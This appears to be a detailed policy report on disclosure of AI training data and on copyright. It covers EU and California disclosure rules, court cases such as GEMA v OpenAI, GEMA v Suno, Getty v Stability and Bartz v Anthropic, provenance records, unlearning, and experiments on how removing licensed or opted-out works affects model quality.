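Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a developer that releases a new general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not retrieval, unless the model is also trained on the pages it retrieves.

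The developer gives the amount of each type of data only as a broad range. The middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The developer also names its crawlers, states when they collected data, and describes how they treated paywalls and robots.txt. It must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

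A developer must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. For licensed data, the developer only has to tick a box and state whether the material was text, images, audio or video. The Commission asks for so little because, it reasons, the rightsholders are parties to the licence and already know about it. But when a studio licenses scripts to a developer, the screenwriters who wrote them are not parties to the licence and may not know about it.

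The Commission did not require a list of works because it decided that one would go beyond the "summary" the act requires, and because it wanted to protect trade secrets. It recommends that developers voluntarily tell rightsholders whether they scraped a domain that the summary doesn't list. But this recommendation covers works that rightsholders themselves put on a site, so a studio could ask about its own website but probably not about a fan site that posted the same script.

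The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, has been able to fine developers over missing or inadequate summaries since 2 August 2026. It will not check whether a model was trained on a particular work. Developers have until August 2027 to provide summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

Developers were slow to comply before the Office had these powers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September and also covers later releases of that model. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines did more to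 prompt publication than the legal duty alone.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. California *Civil Code section 3111* requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system released to Californians since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says the summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition.

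OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how little a developer may think it has to publish. It groups the company's sources into public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found Anthropic's first disclosure similarly general. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their summaries on these two.

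xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over its training data disclosure law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The law firm Jones Walker points out that he decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional.

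xAI appealed, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replied that xAI had not identified one specific secret it would have to publish. Columbia University's Knight Institute supported the state in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), contending that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. At the hearing, according to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

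A ruling for xAI would make it harder for any state to require a public list of works. A law requiring developers to answer individual owners privately might still be upheld, because it would reveal much less to rivals.

### Looking for one script

Suppose the Writers Guild wants to know whether a developer trained on the script of a particular television episode. The information it could get from the two summaries depends on how the developer got the script.

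| Source of the script | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fan site the developer scraped | Names the site only if it is among the top 10% of domains | May give only a broad category |
| Large public dataset | Names the dataset | Should describe its source or owner |
| Small public dataset | General description | Should describe its source or owner, perhaps within a broad category |
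| Licence from the studio | A ticked box and the type of data | Whether the developer licensed any datasets |
| Private data broker | Names the dataset only if it is publicly known | May give only a broad category |

The guild has its best chance with a large public dataset, which it can download and search for the script. The developer usually wouldn't have to name a specialised collection, because it would be too small. If a developer's public text data came to 5 trillion tokens, the 3% threshold would be 150 billion. A collection of 100,000 scripts of 15,000 tokens each would contain 1.5 billion, a hundredth of that. The guild would find such a collection only if the developer had taken it as part of a bigger one.

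The name of a scraped website is weaker evidence, because the developer may have collected only part of the site or deleted the script as a duplicate. Neither summary would let the guild prove that a particular script was in the training data unless the developer voluntarily disclosed more.

A second California bill, AB 412, came much closer. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), a copyright owner could have asked a developer about particular works, and the developer would have had 30 days to list the ones it had used. The developer would have had to search all relevant datasets and records with a method, such as content fingerprints, that could recognise excerpts and altered copies. Owners would not have had to send a usable copy of the work, which the developer might have added to its collection. Each day of delay would have counted as a separate violation,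 with a penalty of at least $1,000.

The bill covered works registered, preregistered or indexed with the U.S. Copyright Office, and sound recordings made before 15 February 1972. Only the owners of these works, or someone authorised to act for them, could make a request. SAG-AFTRA was one of the bill's sponsors, although most screen actors own no copyright in their films and could not have made a request. The bill also exempted models trained exclusively on free public datasets. Owners could search those datasets, but might need considerable skill to do so.

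OpenAI opposed this kind of duty. Its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told lawmakers that developers were increasingly working with copyright holders, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). He wanted lawmakers to focus on specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), and it did not pass before the session ended.

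### What an audit clause needs

A collecting society can ask for more in a licence than these laws require. A useful audit clause would give an auditor access to an index of every dataset the developer used, listing the source of each item and the models trained on it. The clause would have to cover fine-tuning sets and older versions, and require the developer to keep them. Otherwise, the developer could delete a dataset after training and truthfully report that it no longer held the works.

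Developers will not want a collecting society to browse all their training data, and the society will not want to give them clean copies of its repertoire. A trusted third-party auditor could solve both problems by matching fingerprints of the society's works against the index and reporting only the matches. The society would still need assurance that the index was complete, which the auditor could check by comparing the logs of randomly chosen training runs with the datasets in the index.

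The clause also needs a penalty larger than the price of a licence. If an audit has a one in five chance of catching unlicensed training that would have cost €1 million to license, the developer saves money on average by taking the risk unless the penalty is at least €5 million. Royalty contracts in publishing and music commonly make the licensee pay for the audit if it finds a substantial underpayment, often 5% or more. A training licence could likewise make the developer pay for an audit that finds unreported works.

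Hollywood unions already audit residuals, sometimes jointly, by comparing what a studio earned from a film with what it paid writers, actors and directors. Auditing training data is much harder because the auditor first has to establish that a work was used. In a residuals audit, everybody knows that the film exists and who worked on it, the studio needs the revenue records for its own accounts, and the contract contains a formula for the payments.

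A pricing formula helped the Writers Guild in its dispute with Netflix over residuals. Netflix had produced the films it released, so there was no licence fee from an outside buyer on which to base the writers' residuals. The guild's contract required a company in that position to use the price that unrelated companies would have agreed. After the guild won an arbitration over the film *Bird Box*, it announced in 2022 that 216 writers on 139 other films would receive $42 million. The guild's 2026 clause on AI training has no such pricing rule.

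AI licences are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many contain an audit right. STIM requires monthly attribution analyses, which give it information about licensed songs but are not an inspection. A developer that trained on other songs outside the attribution system would not have to reveal them in those analyses.

### Equity's mass access requests

Equity has turned to UK data protection law, which performers can use without a licence or a copyright. The law lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which it must usually provide within a month. In autumn 2025 the union announced that it would coordinate such requests from large numbers of performers to technology companies and producers. Its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, hoped that the work of answering them would push companies towards a collective agreement.

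The method suits actors better than writers, because a recording of an actor's face or voice can count as personal data, while a screenplay about fictional detectives mostly isn't information about its author. If 2,000 performers each made a request that took three hours to answer, the company would need 6,000 hours of staff time. But the law requires only a reasonable and proportionate search, lets companies refuse manifestly excessive requests, and gives them two extra months to answer complex ones. A developer might also reply that it cannot identify one actor among millions of unlabelled video clips.

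Equity does not appear to have published any results from the requests. The Canary (2026) reported that by June 2026 Equity was seeking protections like SAG-AFTRA's in its talks with Pact. Fleming's list of minimum standards covered scanning, consent, pay and the security of digital replicas, but not a right to know what was in a training dataset. The requests may have added to the pressure on producers, but so did the performers' vote to refuse scanning, and their effects are hard to separate.

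### GEMA against OpenAI

In November 2024 GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht". It had gathered its evidence by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics in simple prompts, and the chatbot had reproduced much of them.

The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. It concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised lyrics from the training data, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the chatbot's answers to match them by chance. OpenAI had argued that a model contains only patterns learned from the whole training set, and that the user who types the prompt is responsible for the answer. The court held that a model contains a copy of a work if the work can be made perceptible again, even if it exists only as numerical values spread through the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for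 the answers, since the prompts were simple and the company had chosen the training data and built the model.

The text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes while preparing a dataset for analysis. But it found that a copy that remains in the finished model is not used for analysis and interferes with the owner's ability to sell the work.

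The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and the resulting income, and to pay damages. It refused OpenAI a six-month grace period. GEMA lost a smaller claim that garbled lyrics had violated the songwriters' personality rights. OpenAI has appealed to Munich's higher regional court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

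### GEMA against Suno

GEMA's second case, against Suno, also challenged the training. GEMA had repeatedly asked Suno to take a licence and got no answer, so it sued in January 2025 over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. It had extracted the songs from YouTube by getting around the site's "rolling cipher", a technical measure that prevents downloads.

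To gather evidence, GEMA prompted Suno's generator with a song's title and lyrics and a musical style. As CMS notes, the prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, so a matching tune had to come from the model. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the most similar results.

Suno objected that these prompts deliberately aimed at infringement, but the court called them simple and open-ended and attributed the results to the model's training data and design. Selecting the best of many attempts makes the problem look more common than it is. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a recognisable song, 176 attempts would produce at least one about 83% of the time. This selection matters less in judging whether the model had memorised a song, because even one close match to a complex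 melody is unlikely to be an accident.

On 31 July 2026 the court largely ruled for GEMA. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it again found that the model contained copies, and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original. It found further infringements in the songs Suno generated and in Suno's offering the model to the public. Suno could not use the text and data mining exception, partly because it had obtained the recordings unlawfully. The court also rejected Suno's argument that complying with the AI Act's duties for developers made a licence unnecessary.

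Suno had trained its model in the United States, and a German court would not ordinarily rule on alleged copyright infringement there. To hear the case, the court relied on Germany's Collecting Societies Act, which gives GEMA a special venue for claims about the rights it manages and lets it combine claims against the same infringer. The court then applied American law to the American copying and, in 30 pages on fair use, found that all four factors favoured the composers. King (2026) reports that it distinguished the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings because the models in those cases had not given users copies of the training works, while Suno's had produced songs substantially similar to the originals.

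The court ordered Suno to stop training on the works, including in the United States, to disclose its related revenue, and to pay damages that the court has yet to set. The judgment is not final, and King describes it as not yet enforceable. Even a final judgment might be hard to enforce abroad, because American courts are not bound by a German reading of fair use and may decline to enforce the ban. GEMA has more power over what Suno does in Germany, where Suno hosted its models on local servers and courts can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach of an injunction.

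The two judgments help GEMA most with famous songs. GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, said the evidence showed that AI systems store significant quantities of almost complete works. But that evidence covered nine lyrics and six compositions, too few to establish how much the systems store of the repertoire of GEMA's more than 100,000 members. An obscure song may have been in the same dataset and left no recognisable trace.

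### The British ruling on Stable Diffusion

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a very different result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, had been trained on some of Getty's pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim about the generated images after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

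Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that software could count as an article under this rule. She held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Adjusting the model's internal numbers during training did not by itself turn them into a copy. Getty won only narrow trade mark claims over generated images that carried its watermark.

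The rulings differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA showed the Munich court that simple prompts could produce recognisable lyrics and melodies, whereas the London court found no memorisation in the model before it. The German judges were also more willing, as a matter of law, to treat recoverable patterns as a copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal on 10 November 2026.

Under the High Court's approach, if a developer trains a model abroad and offers it in the UK, a British collecting society would have to show that the model contains or reproduces its members' works. The society also lacks the special venue that let GEMA bring the American training before a German court.

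### The *Bartz* settlement

The lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic* gave the plaintiffs access to Anthropic's internal records, which showed that the company had downloaded over seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. The plaintiffs therefore did not need to make Claude reproduce their books as evidence. Judge Alsup let three authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in two of those libraries. He excluded Books3 because its records were less reliable, which would have made it harder to identify the copyright owners.

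Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 works and pays roughly $3,100 for each, before legal fees and costs. US law sets damages at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the maximum, damages for these works would have been about $72 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle even though the court had ruled in its favour on training.

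To qualify, a book had to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and its copyright owner had to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Many of the seven million files were duplicates or did not meet these conditions. Authors whose publishers had not registered their books received nothing, even if their books were clearly among the files Anthropic had taken.

For most trade and university press books, the author and publisher each receive half by default, but they can claim a different split if their contract provides for one. Educational works have no default split. Authors' and publishers' organisations advised on these arrangements, which avoided hundreds of thousands of separate disputes over old contracts.

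The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries and the copies it made of them, but not its models. It releases Anthropic from past claims over the listed works, but does not license future training or cover what Claude generates.

The payment was for piracy, since Alsup had already ruled that both the training and the scanning of bought books were fair use. The case therefore gives developers a reason to obtain books lawfully, but a much weaker reason to ask authors for permission. The $3,100 per book reflects the threat of damages, so it does not establish a market price for training.

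### A presumption that developers used a work

Most creators can neither extract their work from a model nor afford years of litigation to see a developer's files. Some lawmakers and collecting societies want courts to presume that the developer used the work unless the developer proves otherwise.

Proposals differ in what would trigger the presumption. The Nordic music societies would apply it when a developer had not fully disclosed its training data. A broader bill, which French senators introduced in December 2025, would apply it when any indication made the use of a work plausible. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright owners demand a developer's records through a court if they believed in good faith that it had used their work. If it did not comply, the court would presume that the developer had copied the work. SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians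 support the bill.

Supporters of a presumption of use argue that only the developer knows what it used. Under ordinary rules of evidence, a developer can gain by keeping poor records, because they make the owner's case harder to prove. A presumption would reverse this incentive. A developer with a searchable index could clear itself quickly, while one that had deleted its records would have to pay or settle. German courts already do something similar for live music by presuming that popular songs are in GEMA's repertoire. That presumption is easier to justify, though, because it concerns who represents the songs, and there is no dispute that music was played.

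Critics object that, to rebut the presumption of use, a developer would have to show that a work was absent from trillions of tokens of training data. A small company that trained on somebody else's dataset might be unable to show this, and could owe money for songs it never used. A search for exact copies would also miss translations, excerpts and badly transcribed lyrics, so a song's owner could dispute a search that found no match. Developers might also have to reveal parts of their datasets that they consider trade secrets.

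The Nordic version seems fairer because a developer can avoid the presumption by disclosing. But it would achieve little if a completed EU template counted as full disclosure, since the template names no individual works. The French version would help creators more, but courts would have to decide how much evidence makes a use plausible, and a chatbot's summary of a novel, for example, should not be enough.

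A presumption would also settle only whether the developer had used the work. The developer could still argue fair use in the United States or rely on the text and data mining exception in Europe. Both GEMA cases were mainly about whether the use was legal, so a presumption would have changed little.

### Suing a developer and enforcing a studio contract

GEMA could sue Suno without having a contract with it because songwriters had transferred their rights to GEMA to manage. It could ask for an injunction, information and damages, and use the result against other developers. American societies usually have weaker standing. Under the Copyright Act, only the "legal or beneficial owner" of a right can sue for its infringement, so a society with a non-exclusive mandate generally has to sue in its members' names.

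A union that represents screenwriters can normally act only against the studio that signed its contract. It can file a grievance, ask an arbitrator to interpret a clause and use labour law to request information. This is often quicker than a copyright lawsuit, and the union does not have to prove what is inside a model. If a studio sold scripts to a developer without the required notice, the licence would be enough evidence, but the union would first have to learn that it existed.

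The remedies under the AI clause are much smaller than in the Netflix dispute, where the guild could calculate what each writer was owed. The clause contains no rate, so an arbitrator who found a breach might order the studio to give notice and hold a meeting, but would struggle to calculate damages. The arbitrator also could not order the developer to do anything.

The union's best legal option against a developer is therefore to persuade the studio to sue. Writers for hire are not usually beneficial owners of their scripts, even if they receive residuals, so they cannot bring the case themselves. If a studio won a *Bartz*-style settlement over pirated scripts, it could keep the whole payment unless the union had negotiated a share.

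## Effects on data provenance, dataset composition and model quality

Audits, royalties and withdrawals all require that a developer can find a particular work in its data and look up its licence terms. Scraped datasets rarely allow this, so a collective licence changes the records a developer keeps as well as the works it collects. The effect on the finished model depends on how much text the developer loses and what it uses instead.

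### The record a licence requires

A provenance record holds an item's source, owners, licence and permitted uses. The one below is for an invented song lyric that an invented collecting society has licensed for one version of a model:

```
work_id:      lyric-0048213
owners:       A. Lind 50%, B. Holm 25%, Example Publishing 25%
source:       file delivered by the society, 2 March 2026
fingerprint:  9f2c71d0
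licence:      AI training licence, version 2.1
permitted:    pretraining and fine-tuning of model M3
prohibited:   retrieval, passing the file to others
expires:      1 March 2027
on_expiry:    leave out of new training runs
used_in:      model M3, four passes
```

The owners' shares determine who gets paid. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, lets an auditor check that the developer trained on the copy the society delivered. When the licence ends, the last two lines show which model contains the lyric and what the developer promised to do about it.

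Software can enforce the permitted uses only if everyone describes them in the same terms. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) identifies two ways to standardize these terms. The Open Digital Rights Language is an established web standard for usage policies, and a proposed file called ai.txt distinguishes AI training from actions such as describing, rephrasing or translating a work.

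Developers also need to keep records of the works they exclude. A developer that deletes a novel without keeping a fingerprint of it may collect the novel again from another site in the next crawl.

### Why scraped data lacks these records

A crawler can log a page's address and the date of its visit, but few pages state who owns the text or when a licence expires. Developers therefore tend to record one licence for a whole dataset. For example, *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, lists its main web sources under ODC-By, an open licence for databases. This licence covers the collection and not the documents in it, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1*, so a newspaper article in such a dataset still belongs to the newspaper.

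A licence on a single work can also be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues warn of "license laundering", in which someone reposts a work they do not own under an open licence. They built the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For its web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for notices of Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on standard terms. A page could match because of one openly licensed photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered all the content.

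Conditions on use can disappear when people build one dataset from another. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil model, traced a training set licensed for commercial use to a source that forbids it.

Deduplication then deletes some of the existing provenance records. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Suppose a dataset contains a licensed script and an almost identical fan transcript. If the software keeps the transcript, it deletes the script along with its licence record. When the licence expires, a search for licensed files will miss the remaining copy, and the developer will keep using it. Merging the two records would avoid this.

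Developers use some sources more heavily than others when they mix them, which makes it harder to tell how often a model trained on a particular work. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, repeated their smaller, better sources about six times in a training run of one trillion tokens. An auditor would need the plan for sampling each source as well as the dataset. This plan can also delay withdrawals. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Swiss public institutions whose developers fixed the list of datasets before each stage of training. Changing the list during a stage would have silently repeated some documents and skipped others, so an owner who withdrew a work then would probably have had to wait for the next stage.

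The Swiss team also could not apply website opt-outs to some image collections, because these recorded only the service that hosted each picture or the name of another dataset, not the page where the picture had appeared.

### How licence terms change datasets and releases

Teams that check each item's licence often find they can use much less than they collected. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found that 1,431 of 2,657 research articles, or 54%, had permissive licences. Its author kept the model trained on all the articles private and released one fine-tuned on only the permissively licensed ones. *Enemray* (2026) describes a model for Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic, that its developers did not release. Some of the model's training sources barred commercial use, and others stated no terms.

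A dataset's contents can depend as much on how its builders interpret a licence as on the licence itself. "Share-alike" licences, such as the one Wikipedia uses, require anyone who adapts a work to publish the result on the same terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the openly licensed part of the Dutch model GPT-NL's training data, which excludes such works because a trained model might count as an adaptation. The Common Pile includes them. According to Kandpal and colleagues, KL3M, another dataset that excludes them, consists almost entirely of government documents.

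### When permission ends

The simplest response to a withdrawal is to leave the work out of the next model's training data. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the Swiss team did this for websites that had opted out. The team collected the robots.txt files of the largest sites in January 2025, then removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers, including copies from as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The team kept pages from sites whose robots.txt files it could not obtain.

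Excluding work from new training data does not remove what an existing model has already learned from it. Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, follows the same opt-out rule, but the team made it by training the 2025 models further. If a newspaper opted out in the summer of 2025, the team could exclude its articles from the new training data, but the new model would still start from whatever the old one had learned from them.

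Retraining from scratch without the work is the surest remedy and the most expensive. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a Norwegian model with seven billion parameters took about 50,000 hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $100,000. A developer might pay this once a year, but not each time an author leaves a collecting society. The largest models cost far more to retrain.

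Another option is to keep different owners' works apart from the start. *FlexOlmo* (2025) presents a model in which each owner trains a separate module on its own data, using a shared public model as a reference point. The developer can then switch off a module without retraining the rest. If a collecting society had its own module, the whole society could leave easily, but removing a single member's work would still require retraining that module.

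Machine unlearning tries to remove a work from a finished model. Most methods train the model further to make the unwanted text less likely while preserving everything else. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this by removing several Harry Potter books from Meta's Llama 2 one after another. At first, the overlap between the model's output and the text being removed scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two existing methods cut this to about 0.16, but the model's scores on material it should have kept fell from 0.69 and 0.76 to zero. The paper's own method did less damage. The damage is worst when the works are closely related, and a society's members would also tend to leave one after another.

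Even a low score on an unlearning test may overstate how much the model has forgotten. According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), most tests look for exact or nearly exact copying. Models that pass them can still reveal the content when prompted indirectly, or reproduce material derived from the work, such as fan fiction. Unlearning might satisfy an author who wants a model to stop repeating a chapter, but an author who wants the book's influence removed would have no way to confirm that it was.

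Developers can reduce the need for unlearning by limiting memorisation during training. The Apertus team used Goldfish loss, which leaves out about 2% of tokens when calculating the errors the model learns from. It chooses them using a code computed from the preceding 50 tokens, so it leaves out the same tokens in every copy of a passage. This makes it harder for the model to reproduce the passage word for word, though it can still learn facts and style from it.

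### Experiments that remove one group's works

People often use the same few experiments to answer three questions. A guild may ask how much worse a model would be without its members' work. A developer worried about lawsuits may ask the same about all unlicensed work. Both want to know whether the answer holds for the largest commercial models. Researchers have tested approximations of the first question and, on small models, the second, but no published experiment has tested the third.

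Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of educational web text. The only difference was that one dataset left out sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which made it 8% smaller. On ten general tests, the model trained with the blocked sites averaged 42.5% and the one trained without them averaged 42.8%. That lead came from a single test, and on the other nine the model trained without the blocked sites was 0.3 points behind on average. With only one training run per dataset, neither difference means much.

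The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, which made up about another 4% of the tokens, and the average score was 42.6%. Scores on questions about politics and changing facts did not drop either. One likely reason is that other sites republish news. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with an article from the *New York Times* site. After the researchers removed the blocked sites, 0.267% still did, about three-quarters of the original rate.

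Medicine was the clearest exception. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the blocked sites and trained it on 100 billion more. On questions about biomedical research, the model scored 63.0% when this last batch included blocked medical sites and 61.4% when it didn't. On health and science claims, the scores were 46.9% and 44.5%.

Publishers in a small language can withhold a larger share of the text available for training. Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what publishers' works contributed to language models, and de la Rosa and colleagues trained 17 models of seven billion parameters to find out. Their base dataset had 40 billion words, mostly from the web, open government publications and works in the public domain. With the rightsholders' consent, they built a larger dataset of 82 billion words, including 26 billion from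 publishers' books and newspapers. A model trained on the larger dataset scored 6.7% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks.

They also took the base model and trained it further on different parts of the publishers' collection:

| Works added | Change from the base model's average |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
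| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Some of the gains may come from longer training, since the base model in this comparison did not receive the extra training. But the fiction model was also trained longer, and it got worse. Fiction did make the model's style more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot comprehension, which might show other benefits.

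Training on publishers' works made very little difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. Its original training data may have been large enough that more text added little, or it may have included similar works. The researchers could not tell which, because the composition of that data was not public.

The Norwegian project also led to an unplanned test of collective withdrawal. After seeing the results, some rightsholders objected to the use of newspapers included in the base dataset under earlier agreements. The team removed about a billion words, or 2.5% of the total, and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones.

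### What books and scripts contribute

Evidence about how books affect model quality depends heavily on what a test measures. *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models predicted text less well when their further training left out Books3, a collection of pirated books. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, asked models to fill in missing names in passages from 12,916 books, and the models did better on books in Books3, especially less popular ones. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the reported gain of 21–23% depends on a very narrow definition of performance.

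His objection is fair, because a model that recalls more characters' names does not necessarily write or reason better. The finding is still useful to little-known novelists, whose books may be a model's only source for their characters' names.

No published experiment has removed the scripts of one guild's members from a model's training data. A collection of 100,000 scripts, or about 1.5 billion tokens, would make up 0.01% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 2025 Apertus models. Fan and colleagues removed a share 800 times as large with almost no effect on general scores. A model might still get worse at writing dialogue, and none of their ten general tests would have detected it. These results also don't apply to a screenwriting tool fine-tuned mainly on scripts.

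### Training without unlicensed work

Respecting opt-outs removes much less text than keeping only licensed text. Most of the web pages that Fan and colleagues kept came from sites that had not blocked AI crawlers, and few of those sites had actively agreed to training. Apertus also keeps pages from sites that are not known to have opted out. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, the Apertus developers considered keeping only pages from sites in their database of robots.txt files. That would have discarded about 96% of the collection, while removing only known opt-outs discarded about 2%.

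The Common Pile comes much closer to testing the second question. Its 30 sources include research papers, government documents, software code, Wikipedia and books from before 1929. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two versions of Comma, a model with seven billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token version beat comparable models trained on unlicensed text, including Llama 1, on more than half of the tests. It was good at academic subjects and programming but weaker at everyday common sense.

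In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained otherwise identical models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The Common Pile beat the other openly licensed collections on every test. FineWeb, a large collection of ordinary web text, did best on most tests, while the Common Pile led on two tests of academic knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. People often write about these subjects online but rarely attach an open licence.

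*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a smaller successor to the Comma models with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. The model scored best among open models of its size but trailed the larger Comma models.

Open licences do not give creators the control that a collecting society offers. They allow commercial use without payment, and many authors chose them before anyone used their work to train chatbots. Comma is therefore much better evidence of what developers can do with text that is already free than of what they could do with text they would have to pay for.

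For images, Kandpal and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, a collection of about 70 million Creative Commons pictures for training image generators. In 2023, its creators used it to train models that human judges rated about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, a leading open image generator at the time. Most of the pictures lacked suitable captions, so the team used another AI model to write them. That model had learned from ordinary web images, so the result still depended indirectly on unlicensed work. Image generators have also improved greatly since then, so matching Stable Diffusion 2 is weak evidence that models trained on such a collection could compete with current ones.

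### What goes missing and what replaces it

News is easy to replace as a source of general knowledge, but a model cannot learn about events after its training data ends. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared ten models with cutoffs between 1875 and 2023. All ten were worse at predicting text from after their cutoff, needing 19% to 42% more bits to encode each character. A developer can fill this gap with retrieval.

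Losing one newspaper's archive may also reduce a model's recall of specific facts, though the evidence is weak. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on *New York Times* articles. The model trained with blocked sites answered 28.9% correctly and the one trained without them 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions. A model given the blocked sites only at the end of its training scored 26.9%, lower than the model trained without them. Chance could explain differences of this size.

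The medical results suggest that specialist publishing is harder to replace. Open-access research can replace some of it, and the Common Pile includes articles from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. But open-access research is less useful as a substitute for commercial textbooks and health sites written for patients.

Older books can replace some of the language in contemporary fiction, but not its subject matter. To study the effect of old text, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, all of it out of copyright in the United States (Willison, 2026). They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The modern twin scored higher on knowledge questions. *Introducing talkie* reports that removing questions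 nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved its lead. Missing modern facts therefore explain only about half of the gap.

Poor scans are one problem with old books and newspapers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of Polish text from 1918 or earlier. The scanning software had lost the structure of the text in nearly half of a hand-corrected sample. Models trained on the collection were better than modern Polish models at predicting vocabulary from the period, but worse at later words.

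Small languages have fewer substitutes of every kind. Publishers' books and newspapers made up almost a third of the larger Norwegian dataset. No single English-language guild could come close to that share. Government documents and court rulings help, but they are written in an official style. Developers also add translations and synthetic text. The training data for Apertus 1.5 includes both, and the Turkish model was trained partly on synthetic stories.

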